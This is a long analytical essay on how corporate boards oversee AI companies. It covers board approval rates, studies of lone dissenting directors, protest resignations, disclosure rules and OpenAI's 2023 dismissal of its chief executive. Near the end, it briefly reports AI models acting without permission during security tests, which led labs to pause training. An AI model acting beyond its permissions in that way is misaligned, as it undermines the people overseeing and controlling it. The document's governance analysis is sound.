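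Even this probably overstates how often directors overruled anyone, because in most of the eight cases the company's insiders or controlling shareholders agreed with the outside directors. At Hugel, for instance, every director opposed a grant of stock options. Directors who objected without such support generally lost. When LG Electronics decided to take control of a robotics company, one outside director doubted that the two businesses would fit together, but the other six directors approved the deal.

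The government's count covers more companies and gives a similar result. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless* (2025), boards at the country's large business groups approved 9,581 of 9,618 items exactly as proposed, or 99.62%. Outside directors attended 96 to 98% of meetings over five years, so absence doesn't explain the high approval rate. The rate has barely changed from the 99.5% reported in Moon's *Major Conglomerate Heads Do Not Register as Directors* (2020).

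Families control many of these groups, and critics say management heavily influences the choice of outside directors. The Korean figures may therefore be a better guide to an AI company with a dominant founder, such as SpaceX or Meta, than to one where outsiders appoint much of the board. As a rough comparison, The Asia Business Daily reported in 2021 that the boards of South Korea's state-run financial institutions had rejected one of 219 items and amended five, or 2.7% in total. That is very close to the Israeli figure, though only six items were rejected or amended. It doesn't suggest that state ownership makes boards unusually timid.

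### How often boards remove the chief executive

Boards may exert most of their power by choosing who runs the company, and then let that person decide. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach interpret the Israeli board minutes this way. In the year they studied, the eleven boards rejected about a dozen proposals and forced out at least two chief executives. These numbers are very small, but dismissals were more common relative to rejected proposals than one might expect for such a severe step.

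Estimates of how often boards dismiss chief executives depend heavily on who classifies the departures. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite three studies of large American companies. One used the companies' press releases and classed 4% of departures as forced, while two that used newspaper reports found 16% and 17%. These methods would probably have missed the Israeli chief executives who were forced out but appeared to leave voluntarily.

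In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2021) estimate how many chief executives leave when a company is doing well, and attribute any departures above that rate to poor performance. This means they don't have to label each departure as forced or voluntary. Suppose 8% of chief executives leave each year at companies that are doing well, and 14% leave across all companies. They would attribute the extra six percentage points, or 43% of all departures, to poor performance. With real data, they estimate the share at 38% to 55%, far more than other researchers had classed as forced.

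Some of these people may have left because investors had turned against them or because running a struggling company was unpleasant, not because the board pushed them out. The method also depends on poor performance, so it would not detect a board that dismissed a successful chief executive for taking too many risks. That case matters most for AI safety, because releasing a dangerous model may be very profitable at first.

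### Two boards that both disagree 3% of the time

Imagine two AI companies. At each, executives draft 100 proposals in a year, and 30 of those contain something the directors would object to, such as skipping a safety test to meet a launch date.

At the first company, executives know that the board will reject any proposal with a serious safety problem. They rewrite 27 of the 30 proposals before the meeting and misjudge the other three, which the board rejects. At the second company, executives submit all 30 unchanged. The directors have doubts about all of them but reject only three.

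| | Powerful board | Passive board |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the directors would object to | 30 | 30 |
| Drafts executives rewrite before the meeting | 27 | 0 |
| Proposals the board rejects | 3 | 3 |
| Recorded disagreement | 3% | 3% |
| Approved with the problem still in them | 0 | 27 |

The powerful board changed ten times as many proposals as the passive one, yet their voting records are identical. Let q be the share of drafts that directors would object to, a the share of those that executives fix in advance, and r the share of the remaining ones that the board rejects. Recorded disagreement is then

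q × (1 − a) × r.

For the powerful board this is 30% × 10% × 100%, and for the passive board it is 30% × 100% × 10%. The share of drafts that the board actually changes is

q × (a + (1 − a) × r),

which is 30% for the first board and 3% for the second. A third board could also record 3% because its directors would object to only three drafts in the first place. They might have hired a chief executive as cautious as they are, or the chief executive might have picked directors who worry as little as the executives do.

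For the same reason, a board that gains power does not necessarily record more disagreement. Suppose the passive board gains enough safety-minded directors to reject everything it objects to. If executives kept submitting the same drafts, disagreement would rise from 3% to 30%. As executives learned what the new board would reject, disagreement could fall back to 3%. Someone who looked only at the later years might then conclude that the new directors had changed nothing.

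There is some direct evidence that executives anticipate objections. An outside director at a large South Korean company told The Asia Business Daily that companies often don't submit items that are likely to be rejected. But this is one anonymous remark, and it is unclear whose rejection the executives fear. In a family-controlled group, they may drop a proposal because the family dislikes it, whatever the outside directors think.

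Anticipation also works only if executives believe the board will act. The Israeli directors who dropped their proposed budget cuts when the chief executive objected probably made the next year's budget harder to cut. A board may occasionally need to reject a proposal, or come close, for executives to keep taking its objections into account.

### What would tell the two boards apart

Gathering more votes would take a long time. Suppose an AI company puts ten major releases a year to its board, and the board has a 2.5% chance of rejecting each one. The board would reject nothing in 78% of years. A board four times as likely to reject each release would still reject nothing in 35% of years. One year without a rejection is therefore little help in telling a strong board from a weak one.

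Earlier versions of the proposals would be more useful. If the first draft of a release plan skipped a safety test and the version sent to the board included it, something changed the executives' minds. The company's lawyers or engineers might have prompted the change, so researchers would also need to know what happened between the two versions. A call from a director the day before the rewrite, or an email in which an executive warned that the directors would never accept the plan, would be good evidence of the board's influence.

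Withdrawn proposals also matter, because voting records don't include plans that never reach a vote. If a release were on the agenda in February but not in March, researchers could at least ask who removed it. They would then have to find out whether the release was merely late or whether executives went ahead without asking the board.

Conditions that directors set before a vote are another sign of overruling. If a director agrees to support a release only after the company limits it to a few hundred customers, and the chief executive then proposes that limit, the vote will be unanimous and the minutes may record the limit as the chief executive's idea. The same goes for requests for more data, like those that sometimes delayed models at OpenAI. A record of when directors made each condition or request, and whether executives resisted it, would distinguish overruling from routine cooperation.

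Companies have legal reasons not to keep such records. Mondaq's *10 tips for board meeting minutes* recommends keeping only the final, approved minutes and destroying all drafts. It also advises against attributing questions or comments to particular directors, because lawyers suing the company could use the attributions to set directors against one another. Minutes written that way would be far less informative than the Israeli ones. A researcher could learn that the board discussed a model's safety and approved its release, but not that three directors had opposed the original plan or that executives had changed it to satisfy them.

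## What happens to a director who dissents alone

Directors who vote against a proposal usually do so alone. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) found 859 proposals that drew at least one objection in China, where listed companies must publish how independent directors vote. Of these, 597 drew only one. A director who objects alone nearly always loses the vote, and is more likely than colleagues to lose their seat afterwards. A single ally makes it much easier to object, according to laboratory experiments, but does much less to help win the vote.

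### How much one ally helps

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked American students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Students who judged alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch also put each of a number of other students in a group with six to eight people who were secretly working for him. In 12 of 18 rounds, these people all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student answered. Students repeated the wrong answer in about 37% of those rounds, though roughly a quarter of them never did.

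When one of the others gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many mistakes. In one version, one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off, and students still made mistakes only about 9% of the time. The break in unanimity seems to have mattered more than whether the dissenter agreed with the student. A director who opposes the 1 March release because it will cost too much might therefore make it easier for a safety-minded colleague to bring up the three failed runs.

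Having an ally helped students resist the majority, but if the ally joined the majority halfway through, they gave in almost as often as if they had never had one. So a chief executive facing two objectors may need to win over only one of them before the meeting.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. One opponent had little effect. Subjects gave wrong answers about 14% of the time against two opponents and about 32% against three, and adding more made little difference. A lone director on a committee of four could therefore feel almost as much pressure as one on a board of twelve.

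### A minority of one and a minority of two

Asch's experiments were about resisting a majority, but safety-minded directors also need to change other people's minds. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici, with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, tested whether a minority can do this in 1969. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six people. Two of the six were working for the researchers and called every slide green. The other four said green about 8% of the time, and about a third of them did so at least once. In groups where nobody was working for the researchers, people almost never said green. When the two called only 24 of the slides green and the rest blue, the others said green just over 1% of the time.

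In a later experiment, Moscovici and Lage compared a pair with a single person who was just as consistent. The pair got the others to say green about 10% of the time, and the single person about 1%. One person who sees something different may have bad eyesight, but that is a less likely explanation when two people see the same thing.

Safety-minded directors look less like a faction when they disagree with one another, but Moscovici's inconsistent pair persuaded almost nobody. Directors may be able to disagree without losing influence if they consistently defend the same standard. For example, two directors might insist that engineers explain any failed test before a release, but disagree about whether an explanation is good enough.

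Neither experiment much resembles a board meeting. The participants were strangers with almost nothing at stake, while directors have to work together for years. Asch's students could also see the right answer, whereas a director can't see whether the three failed runs came from a dangerous model or a faulty test. Both differences probably make it harder to hold out on a board. But directors can explain their reasons, which the participants could not, and companies often choose people who are used to arguing. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to boards, though the pressure on a lone dissenter is better established. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 experiments like Asch's from 17 countries and found conformity in all of them, although it had declined in the United States since the 1950s.

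### How colleagues punish a dissenter

Directors can also lose standing outside the company where they objected. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied directors who had taken part in changes that gave boards more control over management, such as dismissing a chief executive or appointing someone other than the chief executive as chair. Colleagues on their other boards then invited them to fewer informal meetings and asked for their opinions less often, which Westphal and Khanna call "social distancing". Directors treated this way were less likely to support such changes again.

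The evidence comes largely from surveys, and some of the directors may have been difficult colleagues before they dissented. But the punishment it describes resembles the exclusion that Kanter's tokens faced, and no company would have to order or record it.

Social distancing should matter less to people who don't want a career as a director. A retired regulator or a university researcher who sits only on an AI company's board has no other boards where directors could shun them. But they may also have fewer friends among the directors whose votes they need.

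### Objections on Chinese boards

Since 2004, Chinese companies have had to publish independent directors' votes, including who objected and why. Jiang and colleagues studied the records up to 2012. They counted abstentions as objections, since a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour. Even so, objections came up in only about 0.6% of board meetings, and about 94% of independent directors never objected.

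Companies went ahead with 92% of the 859 proposals that drew an objection, and about 69 failed. Having allies did not guarantee that a dissenter would succeed. Two or more directors objected to at most 262 of the proposals, and even if all the failures were among them, nearly three-quarters of those 262 still passed. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent. If all three objected, they still needed two more directors to withhold their support.

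Jiang and colleagues studied who objects by comparing directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not affect the result. Lawyers were the most likely to object, perhaps because they best understood the legal risk of staying silent. People who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors objected more often if they were younger or better known, and less often if they had a social tie to the company's leaders, such as having studied or worked in the same place.

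Directors could serve at most two three-year terms, and they objected less in their first term, when they still needed to be reappointed. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) similarly found that objections were more likely once the chair who had appointed the director had left. It also found that 27% of objections came in the last 60 days before the director or the chair left, a period that made up only 4% of the average director's time on the board.

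Objections made near the end of a director's tenure suggest that many directors have doubts long before they express them, and that fear of losing the seat keeps them quiet. An AI company could reduce that fear by giving directors a single long term, or by letting someone other than the chief executive decide who is reappointed. But some directors may have objected near the end because the company was already in trouble, which might also explain why they or the chair were leaving.

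Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of directors who objected left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of fellow directors who had not objected. The objectors were also less likely to get a second term (45% against 56%). Some may have chosen to leave, but objectors left their other boards no more often than their fellow directors did, so they were not simply giving up directorships.

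Studies disagree about how dissent affects a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues from the same board, with most of the gain going to directors who had been little known. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, losing an estimated 10% or more of their yearly income. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, also found that critics lost seats, even though investors seemed to value them. When a director criticised one company, shares in the other companies where the director sat tended to rise. Du and colleagues suggest that controlling shareholders, who often decide who joins a Chinese board, prefer directors who cause them less trouble.

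The studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues counted votes, while Du and colleagues counted the formal opinions that independent directors must give on important decisions. Of 10,142 such opinions from 2005 to 2010, 138 were anything other than approval. Of those, 67 came in 2006 and only two in each of 2008 and 2009. Directors may have learned to stay quiet, or companies to settle disputes before anyone had to publish an opinion.

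Ma and Khanna expect the second effect to be strong, and think Chinese boards may therefore show less open dissent than boards elsewhere. The state is also the largest shareholder in many Chinese companies, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what would happen at OpenAI or Anthropic. But any director whose seat depends on the people they criticise has a reason to wait before dissenting.

### Why directors wait until the evidence is very bad

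Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, built a mathematical model of how the risk of losing a board seat affects directors' votes. Each director forms their own impression of the chief executive and then votes on dismissal. Anyone who votes for dismissal and loses can expect to be forced off the board. A director with mild doubts therefore votes with management, because colleagues may not share those doubts. Directors vote against the chief executive only when the evidence is so bad that the others have probably seen it too. Such a board would vote unanimously for years and then dismiss the chief executive without much warning.

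A later model of the same problem, Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2012), shows that a board can keep a chief executive whom most of its members privately consider incompetent. Each director would vote for dismissal if enough others did, but none can be sure that they will. Strong public results can make this worse, because a director with private doubts will then expect colleagues to back the chief executive and may stay silent. At an AI company, record sales in February could keep a director from objecting to a release in March.

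The seven-seat voting example shows how much allies matter here. There, a precaution needed four votes, and each uncommitted director had an independent 20% chance of supporting it. Suppose one of the seven privately favours the precaution but would pay a price for backing it and losing. This director's vote changes the result only if exactly three others support the precaution. If fewer do, the director loses and pays the price. Voting for it is worthwhile only if

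chance of deciding the vote × value of winning > chance of losing × cost of losing.

| Allies certain to support it | Chance of deciding the vote | Chance of losing | How large the value of winning must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 90% | 11 times the cost of losing |
| One | 20% | 74% | 3.6 times |
| Two | 41% | 41% | Equal to it |

In the remaining cases, the precaution passes without this director's help. With no certain allies, the director should speak up only if the precaution matters to them at least 11 times as much as their seat and their colleagues' goodwill. A very committed director might still speak up, but one who is merely worried about three failures in 200 runs probably would not.

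Directors can call one another before the meeting to find out who agrees. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu find that their results still hold if such conversations are burdensome enough, while in Malenko's model, fear of standing alone can prompt directors to talk. The chief executive might also hear about the calls, so asking around could carry some of the same risk as a dissenting vote.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors who own more shares are more willing to oppose a bad chief executive, because they lose more money by keeping him. Share ownership would do little for AI safety if a dangerous release raised the share price, or if most of the harm fell on people outside the company. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also a bigger problem with AI. A weak chief executive produces several bad quarters before the company fails, which gives directors time to find out that they agree, but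 an accident might be the first evidence that convinces all of them that an AI model is dangerous.

### What a lone objection can still achieve

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that dissenters help a group even when they persuade nobody, because they make others think more widely. In an experiment she published with Julianne Kwan in 1987, people in groups of four looked at strings of letters such as "tNOWap". Almost everyone noticed the word "NOW" first. Nemeth and Kwan told some participants that the three others had first noticed "WON", which is "NOW" backwards, and told the rest that only one person had. Everyone then looked for as many words as possible in new strings. Participants who thought the majority read backwards mostly copied that method, while those who had heard about only one person doing so read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

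A director who loses a vote six to one might still prompt an engineer to check the logs of other tests, or a colleague to ask what else the monitoring software missed. Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A board that assigns one member to argue against each release may therefore gain less than it hopes.

Participants in Nemeth's experiments gave up nothing by finding more words, so the experiments are much stronger evidence that a lone dissenter improves a discussion than that a majority will then give up revenue. Colleagues also have to take the dissenter seriously enough to think about the objection, and Westphal and Khanna's study of directors suggests that they may not.

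An objection can later protect a director in court or from a regulator's penalty. Under Chinese company law, directors who approve an unlawful decision can be liable for it, but those whose objection is in the minutes may be exempt. Du and colleagues describe how the regulator punished Xinjiang Tunhe's directors and senior executives over a false annual report but spared one independent director, Houwen Du, who had said no at board meetings in April 2004. Jiang and colleagues estimate that when a company broke the rules, objecting cut an independent director's chance of a penalty from 44% to 31%.

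Colleagues on the same board seemed to get much of that protection too, as long as somebody had objected. This gives each director a reason to let someone else object. Penalties can counter that incentive. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese boards, found that independent directors voted against management more often after the regulator punished someone they knew from another board for negligence.

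Delaware has a narrow rule under which directors can escape liability for an unlawful dividend or share buyback by having their dissent recorded. A recorded warning about a dangerous model could also make it harder for the other directors to claim later that they didn't know about the danger. That prospect might change their votes before the meeting ends, especially if the dissenter asks for the warning to go into the minutes word for word.

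In China, dissent probably has its largest effect outside the boardroom. Jiang and colleagues found that when a director's objection became public, news coverage of the company rose sharply and its shares fell by 2 to 2.6% on average. Banks lent the company less over the following year. The securities regulator almost always opened an investigation, and penalties against the company became more likely. Some directors may have objected because they saw an investigation coming, so the objection may not have caused all of these effects.

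A lone dissent has these effects only if it is made public. An AI company in Delaware does not normally have to tell anyone that a director voted against releasing a model. A lone dissenter there takes much the same risk as one in China, but without the response from reporters, banks and regulators that a published vote brings. A rule requiring AI companies to report such votes to a regulator would make a single safety-minded director more powerful, though executives would then try harder to avoid appointing one.

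### The second director and the third

A second dissenting director does more than a third to get an objection heard. In Asch's experiment, one ally cut participants' wrong answers from about 37% to about 9%, so a second ally could have removed at most another nine points. In Moscovici's later experiment, going from one dissenter to two raised the share of majority members' answers that matched the dissenters' from about 1% to about 10%.

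The third director seems to add more when it comes to getting the board to act, as the third woman did on the Israeli boards and the third safety-minded director did in the voting example. These findings are consistent, because two people can get a board to discuss the failed runs and still lose the vote.

A third director also makes it more likely that a dissenter has an ally. Suppose each safety-minded director independently has a 70% chance of attending a particular meeting and being willing to object. The chance that at least two will do so is 49% if the board has two such directors and 78% if it has three.

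## Whether a director's resignation changes anything

A safety-minded director who keeps losing votes can resign and say why. Outsiders then learn of a dispute that the board would normally keep private, and investors, reporters or regulators may put more pressure on the company than the director could. But the remaining directors who shared the worry lose an ally and a vote for caution.

### What a group of three loses

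In the earlier seven-seat example, a precaution passes 59% of the time with three safety-minded directors, if each of the other four independently has a 20% chance of backing it. If one of the three resigns, a majority of the remaining six is still four, so the two safety-minded directors left must win over two colleagues instead of one.

The effect also depends on what the board is voting on. The last column below assumes that the company cannot release a model without the board's approval, and that each of the other four directors has an 80% chance of voting to release it.

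| The third safety-minded director's seat | Chance a precaution passes | Chance the board approves a release |
|---|---|---|
| Still occupied | 59% | 41% |
| Empty | 18% | 41% |
| Filled by someone like the other four | 26% | 74% |
| Filled by someone who always backs the chief executive | 18% | 82% |

When a safety-minded director's resignation leaves the board evenly split, the effect depends on whether executives need the board's approval for a release. If they do, the resignation doesn't make the release easier until someone fills the seat, because a tied vote defeats the motion to approve it. If they can go ahead unless the board stops them, the resignation helps them immediately, because a tied vote also defeats a motion to block the release.

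If the other four directors always vote as a bloc, one director's resignation doesn't change the outcome, because the four decide it either way. A director who resigns gives up the most influence on a board where colleagues can still be persuaded.

The two who stay may also find it harder to object, because each is less likely to have an ally at any given meeting.

### Who fills the empty seat

Under Delaware law, the remaining directors can normally fill a vacancy by majority vote. On the six-member board, the four who are not safety-minded can choose the new director without the other two. Dewally and Peck (2010) write in *Upheaval in the Boardroom* that at most companies, managers nominate the candidates whom shareholders elect each year. The new director will also count as co-opted, having joined under the current chief executive. A resignation weakens oversight less if an outside body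 controls the seat and can appoint someone equally concerned about risk.

Research on a change in Chinese law suggests that when directors resign, their replacements can be weaker monitors. In March 2020 China raised the penalties for directors of companies that misreport their finances 17-fold. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that independent directors then resigned more often, particularly from companies more likely to misreport. In a summary of research on the same law, Yang reports that the replacements had characteristics associated with weaker monitoring. Directors had also often objected to proposals about financial reporting before they resigned.

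Management buyouts, in which managers offer to buy the company from its shareholders, raise a similar concern. Outside directors are supposed to get shareholders a good price. *Fight or flee*, a study of these offers, found that outside directors were more likely to leave when a rival bidder later contested the offer, which is when shareholders most needed them. It found no evidence that their replacements won shareholders a higher price.

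### Departures as a warning of trouble

Most directors leave for ordinary reasons such as age, so researchers have tried to isolate the unexpected departures. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) followed independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010. They estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs, attendance and the company's results. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%, as it was for about 30% of the 7,154 departures.

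Companies were more likely to run into trouble in the year after a surprise departure.

| Event in the following year | Average chance | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an extreme monthly fall | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
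| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures did not predict any of these events. Surprise departures are a real but weak warning. They raise the chance of trouble from about 19% to about 22%, so nearly four in five are false alarms. Investors seem to notice only part of the warning. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 0.7% on average around the announcements, then lagged those of similar companies by roughly a third of a percentage point a month for a year.

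Directors may leave because they see trouble coming, so these figures do not show that losing a director caused the trouble. To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 independent directors who died in office, and so did not leave because they foresaw trouble. They found no sign that companies performed worse or had more bad events overall after these deaths, though they could not rule out an effect on extreme falls in the share price. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect bad news.

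The test is less reassuring about losing a safety-minded director. A protest resignation removes the person who was objecting, whereas directors' deaths are more or less random. With only 124 deaths, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They also measured financial outcomes, and a board could become more willing to release dangerous models without any change in its company's profits or lawsuits.

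Directors who leave early to protect their careers may not succeed. Dou (2017) found in *Leaving before bad times* that directors who left shortly before a lawsuit or accounting correction lost more of their board seats than those who stayed through it, and that directors who left afterwards lost the most.

### Whether directors give the real reason

A resignation can warn outsiders only if they can tell it from an ordinary one, and directors have reasons to hide why they are leaving. They may own shares in the company, do business with it or want a seat on another board. *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues) found that departures with a vague, unverifiable or missing explanation were associated with poor financial results before and afterwards. According to the published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*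 (2021), investors react too little to such departures, probably because the stated reasons sound harmless.

When a director resigns without complaint, that is poor evidence that there was no disagreement. Still, a director who cites too many commitments may well be telling the truth, and a struggling company does take up more of its directors' time.

### When directors resign in public

Dewally and Peck studied 52 press announcements of outside directors' resignations from 1990 to 2003, some involving several directors. In half of them, the directors said they were busy or gave personal reasons. In the other half, they blamed the company's management, gave another reason that suggested conflict, or did not explain. Dewally and Peck compared both groups with 52 companies where outside directors had left without an announcement.

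In the year after a resignation that suggested conflict, 58% of companies replaced the chief executive or another top executive, compared with 4% after a quiet departure. Shares fell by about 3% around the announcement of a conflict, then beat the market by an average of 28 percentage points over the next six months. That advantage was no longer clear after a year.

Dewally and Peck believe that public criticism puts pressure on the remaining directors, but they acknowledge other explanations. Directors might resign because they know management changes are coming, or the director who left might have been blocking them. These companies' shares had also trailed the market by an average of 40 percentage points over the previous year, which would have given any board a reason to replace managers. Management changes also followed a third of the "busy" resignations, in which the directors had not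 criticised anyone.

Poor company results also make it easier for shareholders to side with the director who left. However, if a director resigned because an AI company was about to release a profitable but dangerous model, shareholders might be glad to see the director go.

### What US companies must disclose

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, tightened its rules on directors' departures in 2004. A listed company must report a resignation within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose it and publish any letter the director wrote about the resignation. A director who described the three failed runs in such a letter could get them into a public filing. For other departures, the company need only report the event and its date, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on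 Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness*.

Companies almost never report a disagreement when a director resigns. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, searched the filings of the large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2024 and found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed four of them to a disagreement, and the dispute was usually public before the company reported it.

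Some directors who resign quietly did have disputes with the company. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company reported no disagreement, but Eckstein and Granov cite later accounts that he had been frustrated with its plans for the metaverse and had raised his concerns at his last board meeting. Companies keep quiet about disputes to avoid lawsuits and falling share prices, and directors do so because they worry about being seen as troublemakers.

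Private companies do not have to file these reports, because the rules exist to inform investors in public markets. OpenAI therefore did not have to file one when directors who had dismissed its chief executive left the board in 2023. Two of its competitors now have to file them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

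Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI's own listing had slipped towards 2027. Even after a listing, the reporting rule might miss the resignations that matter most for safety. It covers directors of the listed company, but the committee that can halt a release belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. A resignation from only the nonprofit's board might not trigger a report.

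### The staff resignations of 2026

The best-known protest resignations at AI companies in 2026 came from employees, who had no vote on the board. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his departure on 7 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

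Other researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed some of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that Anthropic's more senior employees tended to be more worried. These statements made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, and neither Hubinger nor Marks had to resign to make them.

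David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in early October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which was no longer safe, and that AI companies should copy the backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

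Both resignations gave reporters a named insider and a specific complaint, and Robinson also proposed a remedy. It is much harder to show that either resignation changed what a company did. Before Coxon left, both companies had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission during security tests. Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among staff. More than 1,300 employees of several AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development.

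OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model in the week that Robinson's essay appeared. Constantin attributes the decision to the model's failure in OpenAI's own safety tests rather than to the essay. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed the plan. The security incidents and the July letter had put pressure on both men, and the resignations may have added to it. No public record connects either resignation to a board vote or a delayed release.

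### Whether to stay or leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff at the leading AI companies to quit. One argument for leaving is that even an employee who worries about safety helps to build the models and makes the company look more responsible than it is. If enough skilled people left at once, the company would also have to slow down. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a collective threat to leave can be, though they used it to bring back the chief executive.

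The argument for staying is that the company will replace a worried employee who leaves with someone less worried. People inside see failed tests before outsiders do and can press colleagues to investigate them. They can sometimes also speak publicly, as Hubinger and Marks did, though a company may be less tolerant of junior staff who do so. Coxon attributed another argument to Anthropic's employees, that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. But staff at every company could reason the same way, and then nobody would slow down.

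A director's resignation doesn't slow the work, because directors don't build models, but it gives up one of only a few votes. In the seven-seat example, if someone like the other four directors replaces one of the three safety-minded ones, the board adopts about one fewer precaution in every three decisions. A safety-minded director with three decisions left to vote on should therefore resign only if the publicity would do more good than one extra precaution.

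The law may also discourage directors from leaving. Eckstein and Granov cite two Delaware rulings, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, that raised the possibility of personal liability for directors who resign when the company is in trouble. They want clearer protection for directors who leave in good faith to alert shareholders.

Directors can also threaten to resign without doing so. Suppose one of the three tells the chief executive in February that she will leave, and publish her reasons, unless the company reruns the failed test before the March release. If the chief executive agrees, the board delays the release and the director keeps her vote. If the chief executive refuses, the director has to resign and publish her reasons, or expect nobody to believe her next threat.

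## OpenAI: the dismissal of 2023 and the safety committee that followed

In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within five days. The following year OpenAI gave a committee of four directors the power to hold back a model, and the committee has since delayed some releases with no reported resistance. The number of directors alone does not easily explain why the board majority's decision was reversed when the committee's delays were not.

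### How four directors became a majority

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole company. The directors chose new members themselves, so investors such as Microsoft had no vote on who joined.

The board started that year with nine members. By the summer three had left: Reid Hoffman, whose investments in other AI companies created a conflict of interest; Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked for OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University.

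Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would vote for the dismissal.

| Date | Directors | Votes needed if all attend | Seats held by these four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Summer 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After the dismissal | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After Altman's return | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The four directors who voted to remove Altman became a majority when three others left the board. If those three had stayed and backed Altman, the four would have lost by five votes to four.

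In a deposition for a lawsuit that Musk later brought against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Warther's model predicts that directors who expect to lose will keep quiet like this.

The majority was also fragile. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Toner later said that Altman then tried to push her off the board by misleading other directors. If one of Altman's supporters had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three.

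Three of the four showed some outward signs of being safety-minded, while D'Angelo was harder to classify. Toner and McCauley had ties to organisations that study the risks of AI, and Sutskever helped lead a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

### Five days in November

That autumn the independent directors asked Sutskever to write down his complaints. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussion if he heard about it.

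On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

By the next morning, Altman's supporters were at his house designing a backup company called Phoenix, according to Farnam Street's summary of an interview with Brockman. Investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who by then wanted Altman to return. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman and Brockman.

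By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever wrote on social media that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

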